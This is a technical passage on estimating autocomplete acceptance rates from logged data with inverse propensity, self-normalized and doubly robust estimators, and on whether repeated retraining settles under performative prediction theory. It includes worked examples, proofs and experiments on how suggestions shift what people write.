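To evaluate a candidate that shows suggestion a in context x with probability π(a | x), we replace the weight 1/π₀ with π/π₀. Arnold, Chang and Kalai (2017) did this in *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* for a phone-style keyboard that offers phrases. Their logging model sampled each six-word suggestion one word at a time, so the propensity was the product of the word probabilities. Using almost 30,000 suggestions shown to 74 people writing restaurant reviews, they fitted a model with a higher estimated number of accepted words than the logging model. They estimated this gain from held-out logs and did not test the new model with new writers.

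Inverse propensity weighting is right on average but can be far off in any one log. Suppose that by chance 120 easy contexts received a long suggestion, not 100, and users accepted 48 of them. The estimate for long suggestions rises to 31.5%. Had users accepted every long suggestion, it would have been 110%. The self-normalized form prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n:

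V̂(a) = Σ (yᵢ / π₀(a | xᵢ)) / Σ (1 / π₀(a | xᵢ)).

The extra records now also increase the denominator, and the estimate is 28.6%. This introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

The doubly robust form adds a prediction. Dudík, Langford and Li set it out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), and *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion* (2022) cites it in work on search boxes that complete a query. If f(x, a) is a model's predicted chance of acceptance, the estimate is

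V̂(a) = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ, a) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, a)) / π₀(a | xᵢ),

where the first sum covers all n contexts and the second only those in which the system showed a. The prediction supplies a value for every context, and the weighted errors correct it. Suppose the model predicts 30% for long suggestions everywhere, which is wrong in both kinds of context. The correction is (100 × 0.10/0.1 − 300 × 0.15/0.3)/2,000 = −2.5 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 27.5%. The estimate is also right on average if the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong, hence the name. If both are wrong, it offers no guarantee.

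| Log of long suggestions (true rate 27.5%) | Raw rate | Inverse propensity | Self-normalized | Doubly robust, predicting 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy, 300 hard | 21.3% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 120 easy by chance, 300 hard | 22.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% | 28.5% |
| None in easy contexts, 300 hard | 15% | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |

All of these estimates become unreliable when a suggestion is rarely shown. Suppose the system had shown a long suggestion in only one of the 1,000 easy contexts. That record would have a weight of 1,000, and the inverse propensity estimate would be 57.5% if the user accepted and 7.5% if not. A useful check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a record's weight. For long suggestions, it is 300 in the original example, or 15% of the log, but only about 4, or 0.2%, with the single easy record. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous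 Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting any estimate where it is below 1% of the log. Arnold and colleagues instead capped every weight at 10. Capping avoids extreme estimates but biases them downwards, and in their simulation the capped estimate stayed below the reward that the new model actually earned.

### Deterministic cutoffs and randomized displays

In the last row of the table, the rule never displays suggestions in easy contexts. The propensity there is zero, so there are no records to reweight, but the formulas still return a number. Inverse propensity weighting in effect counts every easy context as a rejection. The self-normalized form covers only hard contexts, and the doubly robust form relies on the model's prediction for easy ones.

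A fixed cutoff prevents the log from collecting acceptance data on any suggestion scored below it. Suppose a suggestion model writes poor documentation comments, users accept 8% of them, and a filter with a 15% cutoff stops showing them. A year later, a better model writes comments that users would accept 30% of the time. The filter's new log contains no comments, so retraining can only keep the old score or guess from other kinds of suggestion. If the new score stays under 15%, the editor keeps hiding them. The low score can therefore be performatively stable, because deploying it prevents the collection of data that would correct it. Overestimates are much shorter-lived, because users see the comments and reject them, and the next round of training lowers the score.

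The editor can fix this by showing a small random share of the suggestions that the cutoff would hide and logging the probability of each display. If it shows 2% of them, each displayed one gets a weight of 50 in the log, and the formulas work again.

Showing suggestions below the cutoff interrupts users. Suppose 100,000 requests a day fall below it and 2% are shown anyway. Users then see 2,000 extra suggestions a day, and if they accept 10%, they reject 1,800. With Cursor's illustrative reward of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, the net loss is 300 points a day. If comments make up 1% of these requests, 20 are shown a day. After 30 days the log holds 600, enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 30% to within about 4 percentage points. That rate is above Cursor's threshold of 25%, so showing all 1,000 comments a day would earn 50 points a day. It would take 180 days to recover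 the 9,000 points lost during the experiment if there were no other findings. A team can reduce the loss by showing more of the suggestions just under the cutoff and fewer of those far below it, as long as no propensity falls to zero. JetBrains gets similar coverage from the periods when it switches its filter off.

Mozannar and colleagues recommend keeping a shortcut that lets users override the filter. It adds some records of suggestions the filter would have hidden, without extra interruptions. But users press it where they expect a good suggestion, and the probability that they press it is unknown, so these records don't replace randomized ones.

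Cursor Tab has some built-in randomness because policy gradient methods rely on the model varying its actions. This variation fades where training makes "show nothing" almost certain. If the model suggests comments only once in 10,000 opportunities, it can recover only slowly from wrongly suppressing them, and an added display rule that requires a minimum confidence might prevent recovery entirely.

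### Scoring new suggestions on old contexts

Microsoft's Copilot teams use another method, pseudo-online evaluation, to score suggestions that no user has seen. They run a candidate model on recorded contexts, and a language model judges its responses using the earlier model's suggestion and what the user did with it. The contexts are split equally among accepted suggestions, rejected suggestions and cases where the earlier model made no edit. The teams track the ratio of judged acceptances to judged rejections. They also count how often the candidate makes no edit, which is probably better than the earlier suggestion if the user rejected it and worse if the user accepted it.

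The weakness is that the judge, not the user, rates the new suggestion. If the candidate repeats the earlier suggestion, the recorded response is strong evidence, but the more the two differ, the more the score depends on the judge. The judge's ratings play the same role as the predictions in the doubly robust formula, but there are no weighted errors to correct them. The judge also can't see what the programmer was doing at the time, which mattered a great deal in Mozannar and colleagues' study of 21 programmers. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar judge, which rates completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and was introduced because the results of running code tests don't always match developers' preferences. Whether a language model's ratings match them any better needs to be tested.

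The Copilot teams checked their test against 20 candidates that had completed a full A/B experiment. A higher ratio of acceptances to rejections, as judged by the grader, was associated with fewer real dismissals, with rank correlations of −0.71 in the first phase of development and −0.45 in the second. The ratio did not predict retained characters, with correlations of 0.10 or lower in the first phase and below zero in the second. Each phase had only eight to ten experiments, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The teams had also calibrated their grader on the same samples. The test may be reasonable for weeding out annoying candidates, but there is little sign that it can pick the most useful one.

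### Users as they were when logged

These corrections all assume that users will respond to a suggestion as they did when the system logged it. The weights change how much each record counts, but the acceptance rate in each context and the mix of contexts stay as they were under the old model. A corrected estimate is therefore still an estimate of decoupled risk.

Reweighting an old model's log assumes that users will behave the same way with the new model, and that assumption can fail quickly. In an A/B test of a completion model trained on editor logs, *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) reports that the share of completion sessions that users started by hand rose from 4.7% to 7.9%. The paper suggests that users had become more interested in the results. Reweighting the old model's log would not have revealed this change, because it happened only once users had the new model.

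Randomized displays have the same problem. The 27.5% acceptance rate for long suggestions comes from users who saw short suggestions four times out of five. If the editor showed only long ones, users might tire of reading them and accept fewer, or get faster at reading them and accept more. To find out, a developer has to run an experiment that gives some users the new display rule for long enough to change their habits.

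## Testing whether repeated retraining will settle

An experiment with a new display rule shows how users respond to that one rule. In repeated retraining, each model is trained on users' responses to the previous one, and users then respond to the new model. Before spending months on this process, a developer would like to know whether it will settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that full retraining settles if the loss and the users' response meet three conditions.

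### The convergence theorem

Smoothness limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. The gradient contains one slope per parameter and determines which way training moves the model. If a loss is β-smooth, moving either a record or the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most β times that distance. A few altered records therefore can't drastically change the next model.

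A γ-strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, and rises above any tangent by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. The average loss on any log therefore has a single lowest point, and the larger γ is, the less a given change in the data can move that point.

The third condition is that users' data have a finite sensitivity ε, as defined earlier.

Under these conditions, one round of full retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most

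ρ = εβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. After t rounds, at most ρᵗ of the original distance to it remains. The acceptance predictor described earlier, with squared error as its loss, has β = 2, γ = 2 and ε = 0.2. That gives ρ = 0.2, which matches the earlier result that each round left a fifth of the distance.

A retraining loop can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still converge slowly. Cutting its distance from the stable point to 1% of the starting value takes 3 rounds at ρ = 0.2, 21 at 0.8 and 228 at 0.98. At GitHub's 2025 pace of three major updates a year, 21 rounds would take seven years. Cursor could run them in under two days, but its users would hardly have adjusted to each model in that time.

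### Why retraining contracts

For two models θ and θ′, let a and b be the models that retraining produces from D(θ) and D(θ′), respectively. Let F and F′ be the average losses on D(θ) and D(θ′).

1. The lowest point of F is a. Because F is strongly convex, its slope at b, measured in the direction away from a, must be at least γ times the distance between them: (b − a)·∇F(b) ≥ γ‖a − b‖².
2. The lowest point of F′ is b, so a small move from b towards a cannot lower F′. This means (b − a)·∇F′(b) ≤ 0. Subtracting it from the first inequality gives (b − a)·(∇F(b) − ∇F′(b)) ≥ γ‖a − b‖².
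3. The two gradients differ only because they average over different data. Sensitivity allows the data to move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and smoothness allows the gradient to change by at most β per unit of movement. So the gradients differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
4. The left side in step 2 is therefore at most ‖a − b‖ · εβ‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing both sides by γ‖a − b‖ leaves ‖a − b‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If θ′ is the stable model, then b = θ′, and the inequality shows that each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from θ′ by at most ρ. A stable model exists by Banach's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a fixed point whenever a map shrinks all distances by a fixed factor. The change in the data pushes the new model away with a strength of up to εβ, and the curvature γ limits how far it moves.

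### When a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing.

Retraining can fail to settle when outcomes are too sensitive to the model. If the loss is squared error and the outcome is 1 + εθ, retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.5, the model settles at 2. With ε = 1, θ rises by 1 every round, and no stable model exists. With ε = 2, there is a stable model at −1, but a loop that starts anywhere else moves farther from it every round.

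Without strong convexity, even a tiny response of the data to the model can make retraining cycle forever. In one example, the loss is yθ times a positive constant, θ lies between −1 and 1, and users' data follow the model weakly, with y = εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. The next round sends θ back to 1. The only stable model is θ = 0, and retraining never reaches it from any other starting point. A second example drops smoothness instead. Its loss has a kink, and an ε of 0.1 is enough to make retraining jump between 2 and −5.

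The failure most likely to affect autocomplete comes from a fixed cutoff in the display rule. Suppose a classifier predicts one acceptance rate for all documentation comments, and the editor shows them only if the prediction is above 25%. When the editor shows them at every opportunity, users tire of them and accept 22%. When it hides all but a small random sample, users accept 30% of the sample. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented.) If the model predicts more than 25%, it is retrained on data with a 22% acceptance rate. Otherwise, it is retrained on data with a 30% rate. Its predictions therefore alternate between 22% and 30%, and no prediction is stable.

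A cutoff makes the data jump when the prediction crosses it, so no finite ε bounds the response. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a measured example. Public schools in Wisconsin gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumped at the cutoff.

A team can remove the jump by making the display rule gradual. For example, the editor could never show comments when the prediction is 20% or lower, always show them at 30% or higher, and in between show a random share that rises linearly with the prediction. A prediction θ in that range then leads to an acceptance rate of 0.46 − 0.8θ, so ρ is 0.8 and retraining settles at a prediction of 25.6%. For retraining to settle here, the ramp has to be more than 8 points wide, because users' acceptance changes by 8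 points across it. The ramp also creates the randomized displays needed to correct the log.

### Full retraining and small steps

The way a team retrains can matter as much as the way users respond. Suppose now that the model directly learns s, the share of opportunities on which it shows the comments, as Cursor's model does. Users accept with probability 0.30 − 0.08s. If the acceptance rate in the log is p, showing a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average under Cursor's illustrative reward, so a show rate of s earns s(p − 0.25) per opportunity.

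Full retraining picks the s with the highest reward on the current log. The reward is linear in s, so the best choice is always 0 or 1. After a period of rarely showing comments, the log has p = 0.30, the reward per display appears to be 0.05, and retraining sets s = 1. Users then accept 22%, the reward per display falls to −0.03, and retraining sets s = 0. s alternates between 1 and 0 for as long as the team keeps retraining.

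This assumes that the editor still shows a small random sample when s = 0. Without one, the rate would stay at 0 for lack of data, and the loop would only appear to have settled.

The show rate s = 0.625 is stable. Users then accept exactly 25% of suggestions, so every show rate scores 0 on the resulting log and none beats 0.625. Full retraining can't settle there, because any deviation, however small, sends the show rate to one end of its range. Small gradient steps can converge to it, since each step changes s by η(p − 0.25), where η is the step size, and so multiplies the distance from 0.625 by 1 − 0.08η. With η = 5, each step reduces the distance by 40%.

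A penalty on the show rate also makes full retraining settle. If the team subtracts 0.05s² from the reward, the best rate on a log with acceptance p is (p − 0.25)/0.1, so the next rate is 0.5 − 0.8s, or 0 if that is negative. With γ = 0.1, β = 1 and ε = 0.08, the theorem gives ρ = 0.8, which is exactly the factor by which each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable rate.

| Round | Full retraining | Small steps (η = 5) | Full retraining with penalty |
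|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Long run | alternates | 0.625 | 0.278 |

The penalty that makes the loop settle also changes the rate at which it settles. With a penalty of λs², the stable rate is 0.05/(2λ + 0.08), and the theorem requires 2λ to be larger than 0.08. Any penalty that meets this condition therefore pushes the stable rate below 0.3125, half the rate without a penalty. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that adding regularization (a penalty of this kind) until ρ falls below 1 can remove the meaningful stable points. Neither 0.625 nor 0.278 is the show rate with the highest average reward once users have responded.

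Small steps succeed here because users accept comments less often as the editor shows them more. This gives the reward a downward slope that the loss alone lacks. Full retraining overcorrects for the same drop in acceptance. If users instead accepted comments more often as the show rate rose, small steps would lose their advantage. In this one-parameter model, both methods would then settle only if the curvature of the loss exceeded the strength of users' response.

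Even small steps can be too large. With η = 30, the rate jumps between 1 and 0.1, which is nearly as bad as full retraining.

The general theorem for gradient steps is less favourable than this example. Perdomo and colleagues require the step size η to be at most 2/(β + γ) and the sensitivity ε to be below γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)). Even for tiny steps, ε must be below γ/(β + γ), whereas full retraining needs only ε below γ/β. When β = γ, these limits are 0.5 and 1. They leave open whether the gap is real or a product of their proof, but their simulation suggests that the condition is cautious. It uses 18,357 records from a credit-scoring dataset and a rule by which applicants adjust three of the ten features to get better scores. Gradient steps settled when applicants responded weakly, even though none of the sensitivities tested met the theorem's condition, and failed to settle when applicants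 responded strongly. A retraining loop that doesn't meet the condition may therefore still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Telling from the log whether a loop has settled

The theorem describes retraining on unlimited data, where the distance to the stable model keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In practice, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, developers stop when the updates to the weights fall below a threshold. But a small update may not mean that the model is close to stable. If each round leaves a fraction ρ of the distance, the remaining distance can be as large as ρ/(1 − ρ) times the last change, which is a quarter of that change at ρ = 0.2 and 19 times that change at ρ = 0.95.

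The show-rate example reaches this limit exactly. With η = 1 instead of 5, each step leaves 92% of the remaining distance to the stable rate, and the first step moves the rate from 1 to 0.97. A team that stops retraining when the rate moves by 0.03 or less would stop after this step, with the rate still 0.345 above its stable value.

Comparing successive changes is more informative than looking at the size of each one alone. If each change is about 0.6 times the one before, the loop is converging, and the ratio gives a rough estimate of how far it still has to go. If the changes alternate in sign and don't shrink, as under full retraining in the table, the loop is cycling. The ratio describes only the path the loop has taken so far, so it can't replace a bound on ρ. That bound requires an estimate of ε, which developers can get only by experimenting on users.

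Limited data also keeps the model changing between rounds, even after the loop has settled. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a model retrained on finite samples reaches a small region around the stable point and, with high probability, stays there, though noise can move it in any direction within that region. Their proof requires ρ below 0.5 and a number of records per round that grows exponentially with the number of values in each record, which is far more than logs of code can provide. A team can still measure the effect of noise by training two models on separate halves of the same log and comparing their suggestions. Changes between rounds that are no larger than the difference between these two models are consistent with a settled loop.

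### Neural networks

A neural network breaks the theorem's assumptions even if users respond weakly, because its loss is not convex in its weights. Users see only the network's suggestions, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) measures how far the data move per unit of change in the model's predictions. The loss has to be strongly convex in the predictions but need not be in the weights, and many common losses meet that requirement.

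Suppose the acceptance predictor's prediction is now the product of two weights, v and w. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 give a prediction of 0.30, and so do weights of 3 and 0.1. The squared error (y − vw)² is not convex in v and w, and the weights may move a long way from one round to the next. The predictions still settle at 0.30, because each round of retraining sets the new prediction to 0.24 plus 0.2 times the old one, whatever the weights.

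Users must still respond weakly to changes in the model relative to the curvature of the loss, now measured in predictions, and each round must still find the best model for its data. Fine-tuning usually starts from the current weights and stops early, so it may be closer to a gradient step than to full retraining.

Fine-tuning on accepted text may also fail the first requirement. In the earlier example, users accepted the first completion twice as often as the second. If the first completion makes up a share q of the suggestions, its share under the next model is 2q/(1 + q). When q is small, retraining nearly doubles any small difference in this share between two models. It contracts such differences only when q is above about 41%. The loop does settle from any positive starting share, but it converges to a model that never suggests the second completion.

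Training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest can also stabilize the loop. Khorsandi and colleagues (2025) study this approach, and the show-rate example illustrates why it can help. With a weaker penalty of 0.03s², ρ is 1.33, and full retraining on the latest log jumps between 0 and 0.83. If the team instead weights the last two rounds equally, the next rate depends on the average of two earlier rates, and an overreaction in one round partly cancels the one before. The rate now settles at 0.357, which is also the stable point for retraining on the latest log alone, though that method doesn't reach it. With the 0.05s² penalty, using two rounds shrinks the distance to the stable point by a factor of about 0.63 per round in the long run, compared with 0.8 for the latest log alone. The disadvantage is that the older log describes how users behaved with a model they no longer have.

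### When users respond strongly

If ρ is above 1, retraining may not settle, but a stable model can still exist. Perdomo and colleagues show that one exists whenever the loss is continuous and convex, the sensitivity is finite, and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded, convex set. A developer might then hope to find it with a method other than retraining.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general algorithm. Its best-known member is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The hardness result holds even when the loss is a simple quadratic and users' data change linearly with the model.

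The hard cases begin above ρ = 1, at a distance that depends on the precision δ the developer wants. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness at ρ = 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for a precision of 0.001. Efficient methods exist when ρ exceeds 1 by much less than this. One of their methods works when the excess is of the order of δ⁴, and they cite another that tolerates an excess proportional to δ but takes longer at high precision. They also prove that any method that learns about users only by deploying a model and retraining on the result may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

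These are worst-case results. In the show-rate example without a penalty, the loss has no curvature and ρ is infinite, yet a team could find the stable rate in a few deployments. Users accept 26% of suggestions at a show rate of 0.5, so retraining pushes the rate up, and 24% at 0.75, so retraining pushes it down. Repeatedly halving the interval between those rates closes in on 0.625. This method works because there is only one number to set. The hard cases involve many parameters whose effects on users interact, and nobody has measured whether programmers respond to autocomplete models in this way.

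### Random mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by allowing the developer to choose at random among several models. A mixture μ is a probability for each model. For each deployment the developer draws a model from μ, and users respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data:

E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ, θ′)] for every model θ′,

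where both averages run over models θ drawn from μ.

They show that any no-regret algorithm produces such a mixture, to within an error that shrinks as the rounds go on. An algorithm's regret is its total loss so far minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round goes to zero whatever data arrive. Gradient descent with shrinking steps has this property for any convex loss with bounded gradients. Retraining on all past data, known as follow-the-leader, has it for strongly convex losses.

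The algorithm commits to a model before it sees the round's data, and its guarantee covers any sequence of data, including data that depend on the model. The models it deployed therefore did almost as well, on average, as the best single model would have done on the same records. Those records are a sample of what the equal mixture of the deployed models produces, and the sampling errors average out, so the equal mixture is stable, up to the regret per round. This result holds however strongly or abruptly users respond.

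The cutoff example shows what a stable mixture can look like. Suppose the classifier retrains on all past rounds with squared error, so each new prediction is the average acceptance rate so far. If the first prediction is 30%, the next ones are 22%, 26%, 24.7%, 26%, 25.2% and 24.7%. The predictions approach 25% from both sides, but the editor keeps switching comments on and off, showing them in five rounds out of eight in the long run. The pooled acceptance rate is then 25%, which is also the best single prediction for the pooled data, and all later predictions stay close to it.

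A team can't replace this mixture with its average, because a fixed prediction of 25% would hide the comments, users would accept 30% of the random sample, and retraining would raise the prediction. However, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that the model whose parameters are a mixture's average is stable by itself if ρ is at most 1 and the mixture satisfies a slightly stricter form of stability. Their proof covers strongly convex losses, so it doesn't justify averaging the weights of neural networks.

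### Deploying a mixture in an editor

In an editor, the developer would have to decide how often to draw a model. Drawing a new one for every request is simplest, but a user would then see suggestions from many models in an hour. The user's habits would form in response to the mix, but the theorem assumes that the data following a draw are those the drawn model would produce alone. Drawing once per user and keeping the assignment for weeks fits this assumption better, provided that users with different models don't edit the same files. However, some users would then keep a model that constantly shows comments, while others would never see them.

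Storage and serving are another obstacle, because the guarantee covers a mixture of all the models deployed so far, so a company would need to keep many versions of a large language model running. For a display filter with a few weights, keeping every version takes almost no storage or compute.

The number of rounds may matter more. In the show-rate example without a penalty, the general bound on regret per opportunity for shrinking gradient steps is 1.125/√T after T rounds. Guaranteeing regret below 0.01 takes about 12,700 rounds, or two to three years at 12 to 16 rounds a day. The show rate would probably get close to 0.625 much sooner, since the bound allows for the worst possible user responses.

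In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops*, Farina and Perdomo sharply reduce the number of deployments needed. Their method resembles the halving search for the show rate, extended to many parameters. Each deployment rules out part of the space of possible models, and a final calculation assigns probabilities to the models tried. Up to smaller factors, the number of deployments grows in proportion to d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted error. They also prove that no method can do much better at high precision. For a filter with 12 weights and an error of 0.01, d log(1/δ) is about 55, and a company could manage that many deployments even if the omitted factors made the number several times larger. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model that RLinf's engineers trained, the same formula gives billions of deployments.

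Both papers assume a convex loss, and the second shows that a stable mixture may not exist without this assumption. Suppose the model is a number θ between 0 and 1, users' data z always equal θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². This loss is lowest for the model farthest from the data, so for any mixture, some other model has a loss at least 0.25 lower on the data the mixture produces. The example is artificial, but a neural network's loss is also not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't cover a language model retrained by gradient descent.

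Habits also weaken the guarantee. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to users whose behaviour depends on every model they have seen so far. On average, the sequence of deployed models then does as well as any single model would have done on the data the sequence produced. But this holds only for the sequence as it happened. If the team stops training and draws at random from the same models, users will have a different history and may respond differently.

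The guarantee also does not limit how much the responses induced by the mixture harm users. In the cutoff example, no single prediction could achieve a lower prediction loss, yet every comment shown has only a 22% chance of acceptance. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, the expected reward is −0.03 per comment shown, or about −0.019 per opportunity over all rounds, whereas never showing comments would give zero. Farina and Perdomo also point out that in some constructed problems the stable solution has the highest performative risk of any solution.

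## Measuring how strongly users respond to the deployed model

Whether a retraining loop settles depends on the contraction factor, ρ = εβ/γ. A team can work out β and γ from its loss function. The sensitivity ε is harder to estimate because it measures how much users' behavior changes when the model changes. A log collected under one fixed model doesn't include any model changes, so the team has to vary the model and measure how users respond.

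### A test with two versions of the model

The team randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of the model for the whole test. At a small random share of opportunities, the editor shows a probe instead of the assigned version's own suggestion. The probes come from a third model that never changes, so both groups see the same suggestions in the same kinds of context. If one group accepts more probes than the other, the users must have changed. Acceptance of the versions' own suggestions wouldn't show this, since one version may write better code.

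The estimate of ε is the difference in acceptance divided by the distance between the versions. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one version of the acceptance predictor described earlier predicts that users will accept 30% of the probes and the other predicts 35%. Users accept 30% in the first group and 31% in the second. The predictions differ by 0.05 and actual acceptance by 0.01, so ε is about 0.2. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so ρ is also about 0.2.

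In that example, the editor displays a suggestion more prominently when the prediction is higher. The probes therefore need the same text in both groups, but each group should see them with the prominence its model version would give them. Otherwise the test would remove the effect it is meant to measure. A suggestion model influences users mainly through the habits they form over weeks, so its probes should also look identical in both groups.

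A single pair of versions gives only a lower limit on ε. Perdomo and colleagues define ε to cover every pair of models, and users may respond more strongly to the difference between another pair. If a third version predicts 40% and its users accept 33.5%, the ratio between the second and third versions is 0.025/0.05, or 0.5. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If one group's acceptance rate is 4 points higher in test files and 4 points lower in comments, the overall rate may not change, so the team should compare the groups separately for each kind of context.

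With several versions, the team can fit a curve to the response. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a protocol by Lin and Zrnic that deploys a range of models, fits a formula for the distribution map to the resulting data, and then uses the formula to find the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. The fit can be wrong because the data are limited or because no curve of the chosen form matches how users behave, and more data fix only the first problem. For example, a straight line through the three versions above has a slope of 0.35 and misses the steeper part of the response.

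### Distance between predictions

The distance between the versions should be a distance between their predictions, because users never see the weights. In the earlier example, a predictor's output is the product of two weights, v and w. One company's model has weights of 0.5 and 0.6, and another's has weights of 3 and 0.1, so both predict 0.30. To raise the prediction to 0.35, the first company adds 0.1 to w and the second adds about 0.017. Users see the same change in both products, and their acceptance rate rises by one percentage point in each. Dividing the change in acceptance by the distance between weights gives an ε of 0.1 for the first company and 0.6 for the second. Dividing it by the distance between predictions gives 0.2 for both.

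Mofakhami and colleagues, whose convergence theorem covers neural networks, measure the distance between two models as the root mean squared difference between their predictions over a fixed collection of contexts. Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from canceling out. If a new version predicts 5 percentage points more in half the contexts and 5 less in the other half, the average difference is zero but the distance is 0.05.

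Their theorem measures the movement of the data differently, so a team that relies on it needs a different ε. It uses the χ² divergence, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared change in acceptance rate divided by p(1 − p), where p is the acceptance rate. Here ε is the largest value of this divergence per unit of squared distance between predictions. In the example it is (0.01²/0.21)/0.05², or about 0.19. Retraining converges if √(Cε) × M/γ is below 1, where M is the largest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction and C allows for changes in the mix of contexts. For half the squared error, M and γ are both 1, and C is 1 if the contexts stay the same, so the result is 0.44. This is more cautious than the 0.2 from the simpler theorem but still well below 1.

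A convenient measure of the distance between two versions of a suggestion model is the share of prompts in a fixed set for which they suggest different text. This measure counts a renamed variable as heavily as a different algorithm, so a team may prefer to compare the probabilities the two models assign to the same texts.

### How many displays the test needs

A one-point difference is small next to the chance variation in acceptance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

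n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

displays. At 30% acceptance and a difference of 0.01, this is about 33,000 per group.

The formula treats every display as independent, but some programmers accept nearly everything and others almost nothing. Fifty displays to one person therefore carry less information than one display to each of fifty people. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of displays per user and r is the share of the variation in acceptance that lies between users. With 50 probes per user and an r of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so each group needs about 195,000 displays, or 3,900 users. Raising the number of probes to 500 per user would only reduce this to about 3,400 users per group.

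Detecting a response also takes less data than measuring it precisely. With 33,000 independent displays per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.007, so ε could be between 0.06 and 0.34. But a team usually wants to know whether ρ is below 1, and in this example a ρ of 1 would mean a five-point gap in acceptance. If the true gap is one point, about 2,100 displays per group are enough to rule out a five-point gap, before correcting for clustering.

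Testing versions that are further apart also reduces the number of displays needed. If the response is linear, doubling the distance between the versions doubles the gap in acceptance and cuts the number of displays to a quarter. But one group then spends weeks with a model the team knows is inaccurate, and users may respond differently to a big step than to the small ones in retraining.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, use a similar split to measure the slope of the performative risk. They shift the model slightly in a random direction for half the population and in the opposite direction for the other half, then divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two versions. For the acceptance predictor at its stable prediction of 0.30, versions at 0.25 and 0.35 would have losses of 0.2075 and 0.2155, so the slope is 0.08. This is the part of the gradient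 that ordinary retraining leaves out. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the method's accumulated error grows with the number of parameters, so the method suits a small display filter much better than a language model.

### Experiments in which suggestions changed what people wrote

Several experiments have compared writers who were shown different suggestions, or none. They show the direction in which suggestions shift people's writing, but they don't yield a value of ε because they didn't measure the distance between the models.

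Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to write captions for 12 images on a touchscreen keyboard. Each person wrote four with three suggested words always visible, four with no suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the model was confident. They called a word predictable if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this rule to every caption, including those written without suggestions, so the measure depends only on the finished text.

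Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words the model did not predict. For example, people tended to write "man" where they might otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player". The difference in length was modest. A chart in Arnold's slides, *Predictive Text Biases Writers* (2021), shows that the largest gap between any two conditions is 0.78 words per caption, with an interval that appears to run from 0.32 to 1.24. The researchers resampled whole participants rather than single captions to calculate their intervals, which deals with the clustering problem described above.

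Longer suggestions seem to have a stronger effect. Arnold (2020) reports in his dissertation that phrase suggestions led to more predictable writing than single-word suggestions did, and that phrases with a positive slant made people write more positively. If the same holds for code, a model that suggests whole edits would have higher sensitivity than one that completes a line.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, came closer to a two-version test. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Participants in the treatment groups had a writing assistant configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as evaluated by 500 independent judges, and the participants' answers to a survey about social media that they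 took afterwards.

The survey works like a probe, since it asks the same questions whichever assistant a person had used. Its result suggests that a suggestion can influence people beyond the text in which it appeared. In an autocomplete loop, data from moments when the editor shows no suggestion may therefore also depend on the model, so a team can't assume they show what users would write unaided.

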